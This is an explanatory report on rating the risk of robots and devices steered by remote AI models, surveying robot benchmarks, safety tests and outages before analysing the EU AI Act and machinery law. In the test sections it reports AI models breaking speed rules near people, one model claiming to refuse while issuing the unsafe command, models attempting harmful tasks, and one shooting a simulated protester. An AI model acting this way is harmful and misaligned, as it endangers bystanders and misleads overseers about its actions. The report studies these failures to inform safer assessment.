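*Infrastructure-Aware Runtime Protection of Co-Deployed AI Services at the Industrial Edge* (2026) describes a factory scheme that avoids this error by classifying agents by how directly they control actuators. Each agent's registration states how severe the physical consequences of a bad output would be and how old its input data can be before its conclusions become unreliable. Agents are safety-critical if they drive actuators directly and could cause immediate harm if they malfunctioned, supervisory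 if they are one step removed, and analytical if they only advise. By these criteria, the novelist's computer would be analytical, while the model that controls the front door would probably be safety-critical, even if the hub has little computing power.

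## What have tests and outages shown about devices steered by remote models?

A device-based risk score misleads to the extent that the risk changes when someone replaces the remote model but keeps the same device. Since 2025, several groups have made that swap with robots. Most compared how well the models did a job, and a few counted dangerous acts. Researchers have paid much less attention to what happens when the remote model becomes unavailable. Two large outages in late 2025 provide some evidence, although neither is a clear case of a device losing the model that steered it.

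### Moving the model or replacing it

*Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception* (Ahmad, Hafeez and Zaidi, 2026) tested changes to a model's location separately from changes to the model itself. A Unitree G1, a small humanoid robot, sent camera images and questions to the model and spoke the answers aloud. The same 11-billion-parameter Llama model took 1,600 milliseconds to answer from a server near the robot and 1,685 from a distant cloud, with nearly the same accuracy. Generating the text took more than 85% of the time on the nearby server, so a shorter distance could not save much.

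Replacing the model made a bigger difference. A Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, running on the same nearby server, answered in less than half the time the cloud took. But it got 28% right on a public set of questions about robot scenes, compared with 41% for Llama. Ahmad and colleagues also wrote 200 questions about what the G1 saw in their laboratory. On these, the small model was competitive at detecting people but fell behind on spatial relations and on how to move around people, which matter more for safety.

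The robot was the same throughout, so its endpoint score would not change. The study is limited because the models only answered questions, so a wrong answer did not cause any movement. Both servers were outside the robot, so the study doesn't show how an onboard model would compare. Ahmad and colleagues also compressed the nearby copy of Llama to fit its GPU, so location may not have been the only difference between the two copies.

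### Skill on an unchanged robot

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on real-world jobs, connected six models to a TurtleBot 4 for *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025). The TurtleBot 4 is a wheeled robot whose onboard computer is a Raspberry Pi, a cheap board popular with hobbyists. The models chose actions such as driving a certain distance, taking a photo or going to a point on the map. Each model had five attempts at each of six office tasks related to delivering butter, or 30 attempts in all. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 (40%) and Llama 4 Maverick in two (7%). Three people who steered the robot with the same tools averaged 95%.

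Five attempts per task are too few to rank the better models, and Claude Opus 4.1 had only one fewer success than Gemini. The gap between 2 and 12 successes is harder to explain by chance. All the trials used one robot in one building, and the models are now more than a year old.

Some of the mishaps are more informative about risk than the scores. Early in testing, the robot drove down stairs until the researchers told the model that the robot had wheels. On another occasion, a model tried to warn people about some stairs, steered the robot closer to take a picture and drove it over the edge. An inspector could have worked out from the robot alone that a fall was possible, but not how often a given model would cause one.

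A newer comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), had each model attempt ten household and factory tasks ten times with a simulated G1. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. Before the scored attempts, each model practised every task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. Two copies of the same model could therefore steer the same robot differently if their notes differed, and an assessor could not tell this from the model's name alone.

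In an August 2025 experiment described in Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight staff members without robotics expertise split into two teams and programmed a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. On the four tasks that both teams finished, that team took 181 minutes and the other took 361. Claude Opus 4.1 working alone got stuck on connecting to the robot. Ten months later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, tried again with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. Opus 4.7 finished the same four tasks in an average of under ten minutes over three trials.

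Opus 4.7 still could not push the ball home with any control. A researcher plugged in the laptop and approved the model's commands, and the timed tasks tested programming, not safety. Even so, the improvement came from the model. Ilie and colleagues attribute it to general progress, since Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics. A supplier could easily release an update that improves robot control without mentioning it.

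Progress has since sped up. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks in five robotics benchmarks that the best available system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every model built for robots. Playground sells evaluations, and its figures cover the best system on the market rather than robots in service. But if an operator always switches to the newest model, a risk rating from the summer may already be out of date.

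### How much the device still matters

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested many models on several robot bodies, most of them simulated. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.115 and Claude Mythos Preview 0.389, so the model mattered a great deal. The body and the control interface mattered just as much, which is a reason to keep considering the device when rating risk. When models had to direct a robot arm's movements themselves, the best one completed 5.5% of its tasks. Models did far better when a ready-made controller turned their general instructions into coordinated movements.

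*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a similar effect on a real two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 25% of the time when it picked from a list of preset movements, and 90% of the time on a harder test in which it worked from camera images and chose the movements itself. The test was run by Toropov's employer, Toloka, which sells data and testing services to AI developers.

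An assessor can inspect a robot to see whether it has a built-in walking controller. Adding separate scores for the device and the model would be a mistake, because the two aren't independent. A strong model may be harmless on a robot it can't control, but dangerous once someone installs a controller.

Newer models can do worse than older ones on some tasks. In one of Berman and colleagues' navigation tasks, the model has to find a way around invisible walls that block the direct path. Opus 4.7 scored 3% and its predecessor 15%, although the newer model was much better at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn. Adding a remote supervisor can also make a robot perform worse. When a language model oversaw a vision-language-action (VLA) model that moved the arm, the pair did worse overall than the VLA model alone, and much worse when the language model was an older one. The researchers paused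 the simulator while the model computed, so these are best-case figures for tasks that need fast reactions. Balancing a legged robot by direct control would take about 83 decisions a second, and the models managed fewer than one.

A ranking by onboard computing power works worst for the drone in *Uni-LaViRA* (2026), because the drone's limited hardware forces it to depend on a remote model. In the paper, one navigation system steers four robots. The three on the ground run the system's models on board, but the drone calls a remote service because a computer able to run a sufficiently capable model would be too heavy and too hot to fly.

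### Which models break safety rules

Fewer studies directly measure danger than skill. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) gave four models the same tools for steering a G1 robot and the same five safety rules. One rule limits the robot to 30% of its top speed when a person is within a metre, and another forbids movement when the person is within half a metre. Each model went through ten sessions of 100 commands, five with the full conversation so far and five with only the latest 20 messages and a summary of the rest. The table gives the number of violations in each set of five sessions.

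| Model | Full conversation | Shortened conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 36 |
| Qwen3 8B | 156 | 51 |

The number of violations ranged from none to 156, depending on the model. The worst of the four models ran on a local computer, so distance was not the problem. Giving a model more of the conversation increased or reduced its violations, depending on the model. The operator of a remote service could change how much of the conversation the model receives without touching the robot or replacing the model.

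One logged exchange shows why a supervisor should not rely on a model's description of its own actions. The operator asked for half speed while a person stood 0.6 metres from the robot. GPT-4o-mini replied that it was rejecting the request, but the command it issued moved the robot at half speed.

These sessions used scripted text and made-up sensor readings. The ranking stayed much the same when Bajrami and colleagues repeated them with a simulated robot, but the physical G1 was spot-checked only once, with a different model. All four models are also small or old by now. More importantly, each of the five rules has a numerical threshold or a simple on-off condition, so a local limit could enforce it. Bajrami and colleagues recommend this for the hard limits, and doing so should remove most of the differences in the table. The study did not test rules that a simple program can't check, such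 as not handing someone a tool blade first, and these would remain.

RoboHarm, a test that the evaluation group Robocurve published in September 2026, used real hardware. Three models controlled the same type of two-armed tabletop robot and received five plainly harmful instructions, such as to stab a baby doll or push a screwdriver into a toaster. Each model received each instruction 20 times. According to *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, GPT-6 Astra attempted the task in 97% of trials and completed about six in ten. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 80% and completed 34%. MolmoAct2, an open VLA model, completed 6%. Downing (2026) reports in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* that nobody used tricks to get around the models' safeguards.

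MolmoAct2 never refused, so its low figure reflects a lack of skill rather than caution. Replacing it with Astra would make the robot about ten times as likely to carry out such an order, with the same arms and permissions. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) counts 22 refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. Taken together, the reports imply that Fable 5.1 refused one instruction every time and never refused the other four. The test measures obedience to someone who wants to do harm, though, and the accident rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

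*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested five models in control of a simulated robot that had to deliver a package and had a gun among its tools. The models were given no harmful instruction. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone in any scene. The scenes were artificial, and a model might act differently if it took them for real. A sensible endpoint score would correctly put any robot with a gun in the top tier, whichever model controlled it, but that score wouldn't help the operator choose among the five.

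*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, both as written questions and with control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing but often misread their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. An assessor who rated the models only on their written answers would have missed these failures. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rate is weak evidence of how often they would occur in real homes.

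No developer's models were reliably safe across these tests. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports the same result from an earlier study, in which every model tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm.

### When the remote half is late or gone

The three cloud models in Bajrami and colleagues' test typically took between 3.7 and 5.9 seconds to handle a command, far longer than the timing condition allows for a continuously moving arm. Someone walking at normal speed covers about five metres in that time. A remote model this slow therefore can't stop a robot in time when a person steps in front of it, even with a perfect connection.

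A model can also fail while the connection is up, and a check limited to whether the server is online would not detect the failure. In an early run, Gemini 2.5 Flash issued the stop command hundreds of times in a row without finishing its answer, and the robot no longer responded. The researchers then capped the number of tool calls per command, and two later sessions hit the cap repeatedly.

*Assessment and Failure Recovery in Remote Vision-Language-Action Deployment*, the Gothenburg thesis, covers milder problems that occur while the link is working. In its experiments, two VLA models on a distant GPU cluster steered a small SO-101 arm. Separating the models from the arm led to outdated action chunks and pauses, which don't show up when researchers test a model by itself. The main source of delay depended on the settings. Cropping the images, for example, could shift it between the network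 and the GPU. The large gains from the thesis's recovery monitor came in trials where people made the gripper miss, so they don't show how an arm behaves when the connection fails.

The best evidence about lost connections comes from consumer products. On October 20, 2025, a fault in the system that manages network addresses for one of Amazon's database services disrupted the company's cloud region in northern Virginia for more than 14 hours. Ring doorbells and the Alexa voice assistant stopped working for many people. Some owners of Eight Sleep mattress covers, which heat and cool a bed on instructions from the company's servers, reported that their beds were stuck too warm or in a raised position. Eight Sleep soon added a way to control the bed directly from a phone over Bluetooth.

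Most of what failed that day was ordinary cloud software, such as databases and logins. Alexa comes closest to a remotely steered deployment because it interprets speech in the cloud, but the fault did not begin in its language model. The outage is still relevant because a device that waits for instructions is left without them whatever the cause. The harm that follows, such as the home hub leaving its heater off all night, depends on what the endpoint does when no command comes.

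On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left about 130,000 customers without electricity and turned traffic lights dark. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service. This was not a failure of remote AI, because the software that drives these cars runs on computers inside them. Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Sometimes, however, a car asks a remote worker to confirm what it sees. The power cut caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited too long for an answer.

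So those cars had a model but lacked timely human help. A rating that gives credit for human oversight would have counted the remote workers as a safeguard, and on an ordinary day they probably are one. The trouble was that many cars needed help at once, much as in the fleet calculation. An assessor should therefore ask how many devices each remote worker can help at the same time. Stopping isn't always safe when a device gets no reply, either. It is safer for a warehouse robot in an empty aisle than for a car in the middle of a junction, and a drone has to be able to land without help.

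### Which errors have direct evidence

The evidence is strongest for the claim that the same device can do very different things under different models. Butter-Bench and RoboHarm show this on real robots, and several simulations produced similar results. Nobody has measured harm in everyday use, such as injuries per thousand robot-years, so it remains unclear how often a change of model would move a deployment into a different tier. Project Fetch supports the claim that a rating goes out of date, but only for skill. Testing that claim for risk would require following a product in service through an update and counting incidents before and after.

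Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code also gives direct evidence that human approval is a weak safeguard, but it concerned commands on a computer, not robots. The Amazon outage shows that many devices in a fleet can stop together. The more alarming possibility that a shared model sends thousands of devices the same wrong command is still supported only by arithmetic, as are the estimates of what many individually harmless devices could do together. Reasoning about how such systems work is the basis for the warnings that a remote service might raise a speed cap or use a stored password to get around a restriction, and that a powerful but isolated computer would score too high.

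## When does the EU AI Act treat a remotely steered system as high-risk?

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by their purpose and by the product laws that cover them, not by an endpoint score. It does not put a home hub in a lower risk class for having a cheap processor, or an agent for asking permission before every step. If the Act misjudges remotely steered deployments, endpoint scoring is not the cause.

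The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The EU bans practices at the top level, such as social scoring, and leaves systems at the bottom largely unregulated. High-risk systems are on the second-highest level. A company may sell them, but it must first manage their risks, document how they work and make sure people can oversee them. Most of these duties fall on the *provider*, the party that places a system on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system professionally.

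### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6 of the Act sets out two routes into the high-risk class. Under the product route, a system must be a safety component of a product covered by a law in Annex I, or be such a product itself. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, which generally means an independent body must check it before it goes on sale. Annex I lists laws on lifts, toys, radio equipment, medical devices, machinery and several other product groups.

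Annex III of the Act lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system is high-risk if its provider intends it for one of these uses, unless a narrow exemption applies. The list is exhaustive, so an unlisted use does not make a system high-risk, however dangerous that use may be.

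Neither route depends on where the model runs or how much computing power it uses. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities, but it does this through separate duties for their developers. Autonomy has only a small role. The Act defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy", which helps to distinguish AI from ordinary software but not one risk class from another. Under Article 7, the Commission also weighs autonomy, among other factors, when it considers adding a use to Annex III. That decision covers a whole category of systems, so an individual deployment does not get a lower class for being less autonomous.

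The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) is the most detailed official guide to Article 6. In paragraph 22, the most important one for remotely steered systems, the Commission states that an AI system can qualify as high-risk under the product route whether it is inside the product or reaches the market separately, for example as a software update, an add-on or a "remote service". On this reading, a manufacturer cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by moving the model from the device to a data centre.

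The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with final authority. They also appear to have been unfinished in late November 2026. The original deadline was 2 February, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The European Commission's help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, says that consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, with formal adoption to follow. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year. Uuk (2026), in the 24 November issue of *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists no adoption among the official developments.

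### What makes an AI system a safety component

The Act defines a *safety component* as a part of a product or AI system that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The European Commission considers meeting either test enough.

A system meets the safety-function test if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, as shown by the instructions, technical documents and sales material. The provider has less control over the result of the failure test, which depends on how the system works and what happens when it fails. The table gives some of the Commission's examples.

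| AI system | Purpose | What a failure could cause | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system that stops a robot when a person enters its cell | Preventing injury | Injury | Yes, because of its safety function |
| Software that times a lift's doors and detects obstacles | Efficient operation | Injury | Yes, because of its possible failure |
| Software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance | Saving energy | Fire, explosion or carbon monoxide, if the appliance's design allows it | Yes, because of its possible failure |
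| Smart thermostat that learns a household's routines | Comfort and saving energy | Discomfort or higher bills | No |
| Music recommender in a connected toy | Entertainment | Nothing dangerous | No |

The Commission says a thermostat is a safety component if its failure could endanger health, not merely cause discomfort. A footnote lists smart door locks, thermostats and child locks as possible cases, depending on the product's design and foreseeable conditions of use, especially when children or vulnerable people are involved. A provider that can foresee frail customers therefore has to consider how a night without heating would affect them.

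The failure test suits remotely steered devices fairly well because the Commission counts late answers and loss of availability as failures, along with wrong outputs. A dropped connection or an overloaded server should therefore count if it puts someone in danger. The danger must also exist in the product as built, not just in theory, so a local limit can affect the result. The home hub's cut-out stops the heater from overheating whatever the model commands, so the risk of fire probably drops out of the assessment, though the risk of a cold bedroom remains.

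Purely financial loss and damage to someone's reputation don't count as danger under this test. Unfairly ranking job applicants therefore can't make an agent a safety component, and only the use route can cover that harm.

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation keeps both tests and adds to the definition that a component has a "safety function" if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. This explanation matches the Commission's draft. The regulation also inserts three paragraphs, 1a to 1c, into Article 6.

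Paragraph 1a excludes AI systems from the safety-component category if their sole use is for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Without paragraph 1b, this could exempt many remotely steered devices, since moving boxes is automation and unlocking a door by voice is a convenience. Paragraph 1b applies "notwithstanding" paragraph 1a, so it prevails if the two conflict, and it makes an AI system a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A provider whose robot serves only to automate work therefore still has to check whether a malfunction would put someone in danger, because paragraph 1a doesn't exempt systems that pose that risk.

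Paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety, whereas the definition also covers danger to property. On a literal reading, paragraph 1a exempts an automation system that can damage goods but cannot reach a person, and paragraph 1b does not undo that exemption. The warehouse robot might be exempt for this reason if it worked in a sealed hall with nobody inside. The Commission's draft does not settle the point, because it still quotes the old definition.

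### Which products need outside assessment

Many remotely steered devices will meet the first condition of the product route but not the second, which requires a third-party assessment. EU product laws draw on standard assessment procedures called modules A to H. In module A, the manufacturer checks its own product. Nearly all the others involve a notified body at some stage of design or production. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to do this work.

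Some laws allow module A only if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU has recognised. It is debatable whether a product "requires" third-party assessment if its manufacturer can avoid one by following these standards. The European Commission holds that it does for classification purposes, because manufacturers could otherwise set their own risk class by choosing a procedure. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that this broad reading covers more systems than businesses may have assumed.

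The July regulation supports the Commission against the objection that a product doesn't require an outside check if its manufacturer can lawfully do without one. In it, the European Parliament and Council confirm that manufacturers of products with high-risk AI may keep using the option based on standards. That confirmation would be pointless if having the option took a product out of the high-risk class.

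For now the option has little practical value for high-risk AI. A manufacturer that uses it must also apply harmonised standards, or official specifications that take their place, for the Act's own technical requirements. The European Parliament reports that only one AI standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026 and that the rest were still in development.

Paragraph 1c excludes products that need an outside check only because of risks other than those to health and safety. It mentions radio spectrum and electromagnetic interference, so it matters for anything with a wireless link. The Commission notes in the draft that the EU's Radio Equipment Directive lets a manufacturer assess the safety of its own device without a notified body, even if it doesn't follow harmonised standards. The device may still need an outside check of how it uses radio frequencies, but under paragraph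 1c that check alone no longer satisfies the second condition of the product route.

### Models that can do almost anything

The use route depends on a system's *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider states for it. The European Commission looks for this in the instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents. General-purpose systems are harder to classify because they can do many things. For example, an agent may be able to rank job applicants even if its provider never mentions recruitment.

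Under paragraph 12 of the draft, if a provider presents such a system as broadly applicable without consistently limiting its use or excluding high-risk uses, the Commission treats high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose. This applies especially when those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's capabilities. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider promotes the same use elsewhere. For example, the Commission would consider an agent high-risk if its provider advertised it for all kinds of office work and showed it shortlisting job applicants in a demonstration video, even if the terms of service forbade hiring decisions.

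Under this paragraph, the remote model's capability can affect the system's risk class, because a more capable model makes more high-risk uses feasible and its provider has more uses to exclude. The Act distinguishes intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", however. A provider could therefore argue in court that the Commission has stretched a definition based on intention to cover whatever a system might be used for. The Commission could answer that a provider who advertises a system for all uses intends all of them.

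Even a clear exclusion of high-risk uses doesn't free the provider's customers from responsibility. If an employer ranks applicants with a general-purpose agent whose provider has properly excluded recruitment, the employer has changed the agent's intended purpose and takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system under Article 25.

### Dividing the work, or adding a person

If several AI systems belong to a more complex one, and their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, the European Commission says "the combined configuration is treated as a single AI system". A provider therefore could not avoid the high-risk class just by dividing the work among several models, with one extracting facts from each application, another scoring them and a third sorting the scores, even if each looked like a minor clerical aid. The Commission applies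 the same principle to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

A module that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption if the whole system influences key aspects of the decision. It can stay outside the high-risk class if it is genuinely separable from the system and its output does not materially influence how anyone examines an individual case. For example, a program that books interview rooms after the recruiter has settled the shortlist would probably stay outside the class.

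The rule adds less for most remotely steered deployments than its wording suggests, because it combines AI systems and an endpoint that only relays commands usually isn't one. The recruiter's add-on only copies text and files a result, so it is part of the AI system that contains the agent. The rule also appears only in the Commission's chapter on Annex III. For products, the failure test and paragraph 22, on remote services, lead to a similar result because both cover models that run elsewhere.

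The whole-configuration rule covers systems that contribute to the same decision, not a fleet of separate devices that share a model. Ten thousand home hubs are units of one product, and the chance that they all fail on the same day does not change their risk class.

Many rating schemes for AI agents give a lower score if a person must approve each action. The Commission rejects this for the uses in Annex III, because a person's approval does not change what a system is for. The Act instead requires human oversight of systems that are already high-risk. This seems safer, because paid testers in an Anthropic experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

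Human involvement can still affect the classification indirectly. Article 6(3) exempts some systems whose use is listed in Annex III from the high-risk class, for example those that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, or only prepare for an assessment. What people do themselves can help show that the system's task is this limited. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and the Commission stresses that a provider cannot obtain it simply by adding a person to the process.

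### Dates and borders

The July regulation postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the product route. The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to a lack of standards and of national authorities ready to enforce the rules.

A provider that lawfully placed at least one unit of a system on the EU market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

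Some remotely steered systems could stay exempt for years while the model making their decisions keeps changing, if a new remote model doesn't count as a significant change. Recital 177 of the original Act equates such a change with a "substantial modification", which is roughly one that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. If a provider launches a recruitment agent in November 2027 and gives it a much stronger model a year later, it has arguably made such a change, but it could argue that this was a routine update to a product that still does the same job.

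Providers cannot avoid the Act by putting their servers abroad. Article 2 covers any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. Recital 22 gives the example of an EU company that hires a foreign firm to run a high-risk system on data from the EU and send back the results. Without the rule on output, a California contractor that ranked job applicants for a Berlin employer could argue that it had neither sold nor used an AI system in the EU.

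A command to a motor or a lock probably counts as output, because the Act's definition of an AI system includes decisions that influence physical environments. The recital refers to output *intended* for use in the EU, while the article mentions only its use there, so a foreign provider may have a defence if a customer connects a device in Europe without the provider's knowledge.

### Classifying the three constructed cases

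The home hub's cloud model decides when to unlock the door and when to heat, so the deployment contains an AI system. The hub has a radio link, so it is covered by the Radio Equipment Directive, one of the laws in Annex I. If the provider sells the hub purely for comfort and convenience, it has no safety function, but a malfunction could let in an intruder or leave a frail resident without heating all night. In that case, paragraph 1b overrides the exclusion for convenience, so the AI system is probably a safety component.

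The product route also requires that the hub need an outside assessment. The directive lets the manufacturer assess the hub's safety itself, and under paragraph 1c an outside check of the hub's use of radio frequencies would not count. The directive can also require an outside check of cybersecurity, which is a closer call because someone who hacks a lock can endanger the people inside. But the directive's cybersecurity rules are meant to protect networks and personal data and to prevent fraud, so paragraph 1c probably excludes this check too, and the product route would then not apply. The nearest entry in Annex III covers safety components in the supply of heating as critical infrastructure, and one household's heater is not critical infrastructure. The hub is therefore probably not high-risk.

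A change of purpose could make the hub high-risk, even with the same box, lock and model. If the provider marketed it for monitoring patients at home, medical device law might apply and might require outside assessment.

The recruiter's browser add-on is easier to classify. The remote agent that ranks the applicants is again an AI system. None of the product laws in Annex I covers such an add-on, so it can be high-risk only if Annex III lists its use. Annex III lists systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates, and the European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

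The exemption in Article 6(3) doesn't apply, because evaluating applicants from their personal data is profiling, which rules it out. The ranking also shapes the recruiter's decision, so it does more than prepare for it. The system is therefore high-risk, even though the recruiter has the last word, the add-on itself only copies and files text, and the agent may run outside the EU. Its provider will have to meet the requirements from 2 December 2027 unless the reprieve for older systems applies.

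The warehouse robot is machinery. Its remote model is meant to automate work, so it performs no safety function, but a wrong command could drive the arm or the moving base into someone. The speed cap and the bumper reduce this danger but probably do not remove it. If the danger remains, the system that steers the robot is a safety component under paragraph 1b. It is still unclear whether the robot needs third-party assessment. Under the Commission's draft, that depends on whether the robot falls into one of the categories of machinery listed in the EU's Machinery Regulation. If it does, its AI system is high-risk, although machinery law will set the detailed requirements because the July regulation moved machinery to another part of the AI Act's Annex I.

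### A stronger model in the same class

The main weakness of this approach is that a system's class may not change when its remote model does. Suppose the provider of the home hub installs a far more capable model, or a far less careful one. The hub stays outside the high-risk class because the manufacturer can still assess its safety itself and Annex III still has no entry for private front doors. Two hubs with the same purpose and product category will always share a class, even if their remote models make one much more dangerous. The argument against endpoint scores therefore applies here in a modified form, since the Act avoids the mistake of rating the device's computing power but its classes can still fail to reflect a change in the model.

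A system's risk class largely determines whether the Act requires anyone to examine how its model performs. The provider of a high-risk system has to show that the system is accurate, robust and secure, and one with an unreliable model might not meet that requirement. The provider of the hub has no such duty under the high-risk rules, even though the choice of model can make a large difference, as the test of safety rules for the G1 robot showed.

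The same model can be part of a high-risk system in one product and not in another, solely because of the product laws on which the Act relies. If the hub's model also timed the doors of the building's lift, it would be a safety component there too. EU law requires a notified body for lifts, so the lift's AI system would be high-risk, while the system that opens the front door would not. The EU adopted the Radio Equipment Directive in 2014, before any language model could control a household's front door.

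This gap is hard to close. The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses, but Article 7 limits it to the eight existing areas, none of which covers ordinary household devices. Legislators could bring smart locks in through the product route, but they would probably have to change product law so that the locks need an outside safety assessment.

In its draft, the European Commission argues that the rules should focus on a closed list of uses to spare most AI systems unnecessary duties. If the risk class depended on the power of the remote model, every lamp and coffee machine connected to a leading language model could become high-risk. A class based on purpose is also more predictable, because the provider can determine it before launch and it doesn't change each time the company running the model updates it.

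This reply is convincing for the lamp but weaker for the hub. The Act's failure test already separates the two, since a faulty lock command can endanger someone and a faulty lamp command rarely does. The hub stays out of the high-risk class only because radio law lets its manufacturer assess its safety without an outside assessor, a rule based on a judgement about radio equipment in general. But dropping the condition of outside assessment would bring in many cheap appliances that could hurt someone only in rare circumstances, and their makers would face much the same duties as the makers of surgical robots. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how often remotely steered appliances harm people, which nobody has measured.

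## How do EU product safety and liability laws treat a device whose model runs elsewhere?

The warehouse robot's AI system is high-risk under the AI Act's product route only if machinery law requires an outside body to assess the robot. Machinery law probably doesn't require this, because the model that steers the robot has no safety function as that law defines the term. EU cybersecurity and product liability laws define a product more broadly and can treat the remote model as part of it.

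### Robots move to machinery law

Until July 2026, machinery was listed in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, so the Act's requirements would have applied directly to high-risk AI in a robot. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved machinery to Section B. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, only a few of the Act's provisions now apply directly to machines. The Act still determines which AI systems in machines are high-risk, but the duties for those systems will come from machinery law. The European Commission must add them to that law through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The acts must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, human oversight, record-keeping and incident reports, and must apply by 2 August 2028.

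The Machinery Directive of 2006 covers robots until 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces it. Dealers can keep selling machines that manufacturers lawfully placed on the market before then. For about eighteen months after the change, new robots will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's own rules on software, connections and autonomous machines, but not the AI requirements still to come.

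Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that the move to Section B leaves workers' safeguards delayed and uncertain. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake never engages, and no record shows the driver why. The move didn't cause the delay, since the same regulation postponed the AI Act's product rules to August 2028 anyway, but it does make the content of the rules less certain. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French body on occupational risks, likewise says that the aim is to reorganise the duties, not to remove them, but that the effect depends on delegated acts the Commission has yet to adopt.

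Ståhl and Romani's complaint about records is stronger. The Machinery Regulation requires some AI safety systems to record data on their decisions and keep it for a year, but only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies. This rule gives the forklift driver no right to see the data.

### Which machines need an outside assessment

Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the machines and parts that may need a notified body. The six categories in Part A always need one. For those in Part B, such as many circular saws and presses, manufacturers can assess their own products if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, as the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm. Manufacturers assess products not listed in the annex themselves.

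Neither part lists mobile robots or robot arms. But two categories in Part A concern AI:

- **Point 5** covers safety components whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving" and that perform safety functions "using machine learning approaches".
- **Point 6** covers machinery with "embedded systems" of that kind that have not been placed on the market independently.

In machinery law, a safety function carries out a protective measure meant to eliminate or reduce a risk. Stopping a robot when someone steps in front of it is a safety function, but choosing which box it picks up is not, even though a bad choice might injure someone.

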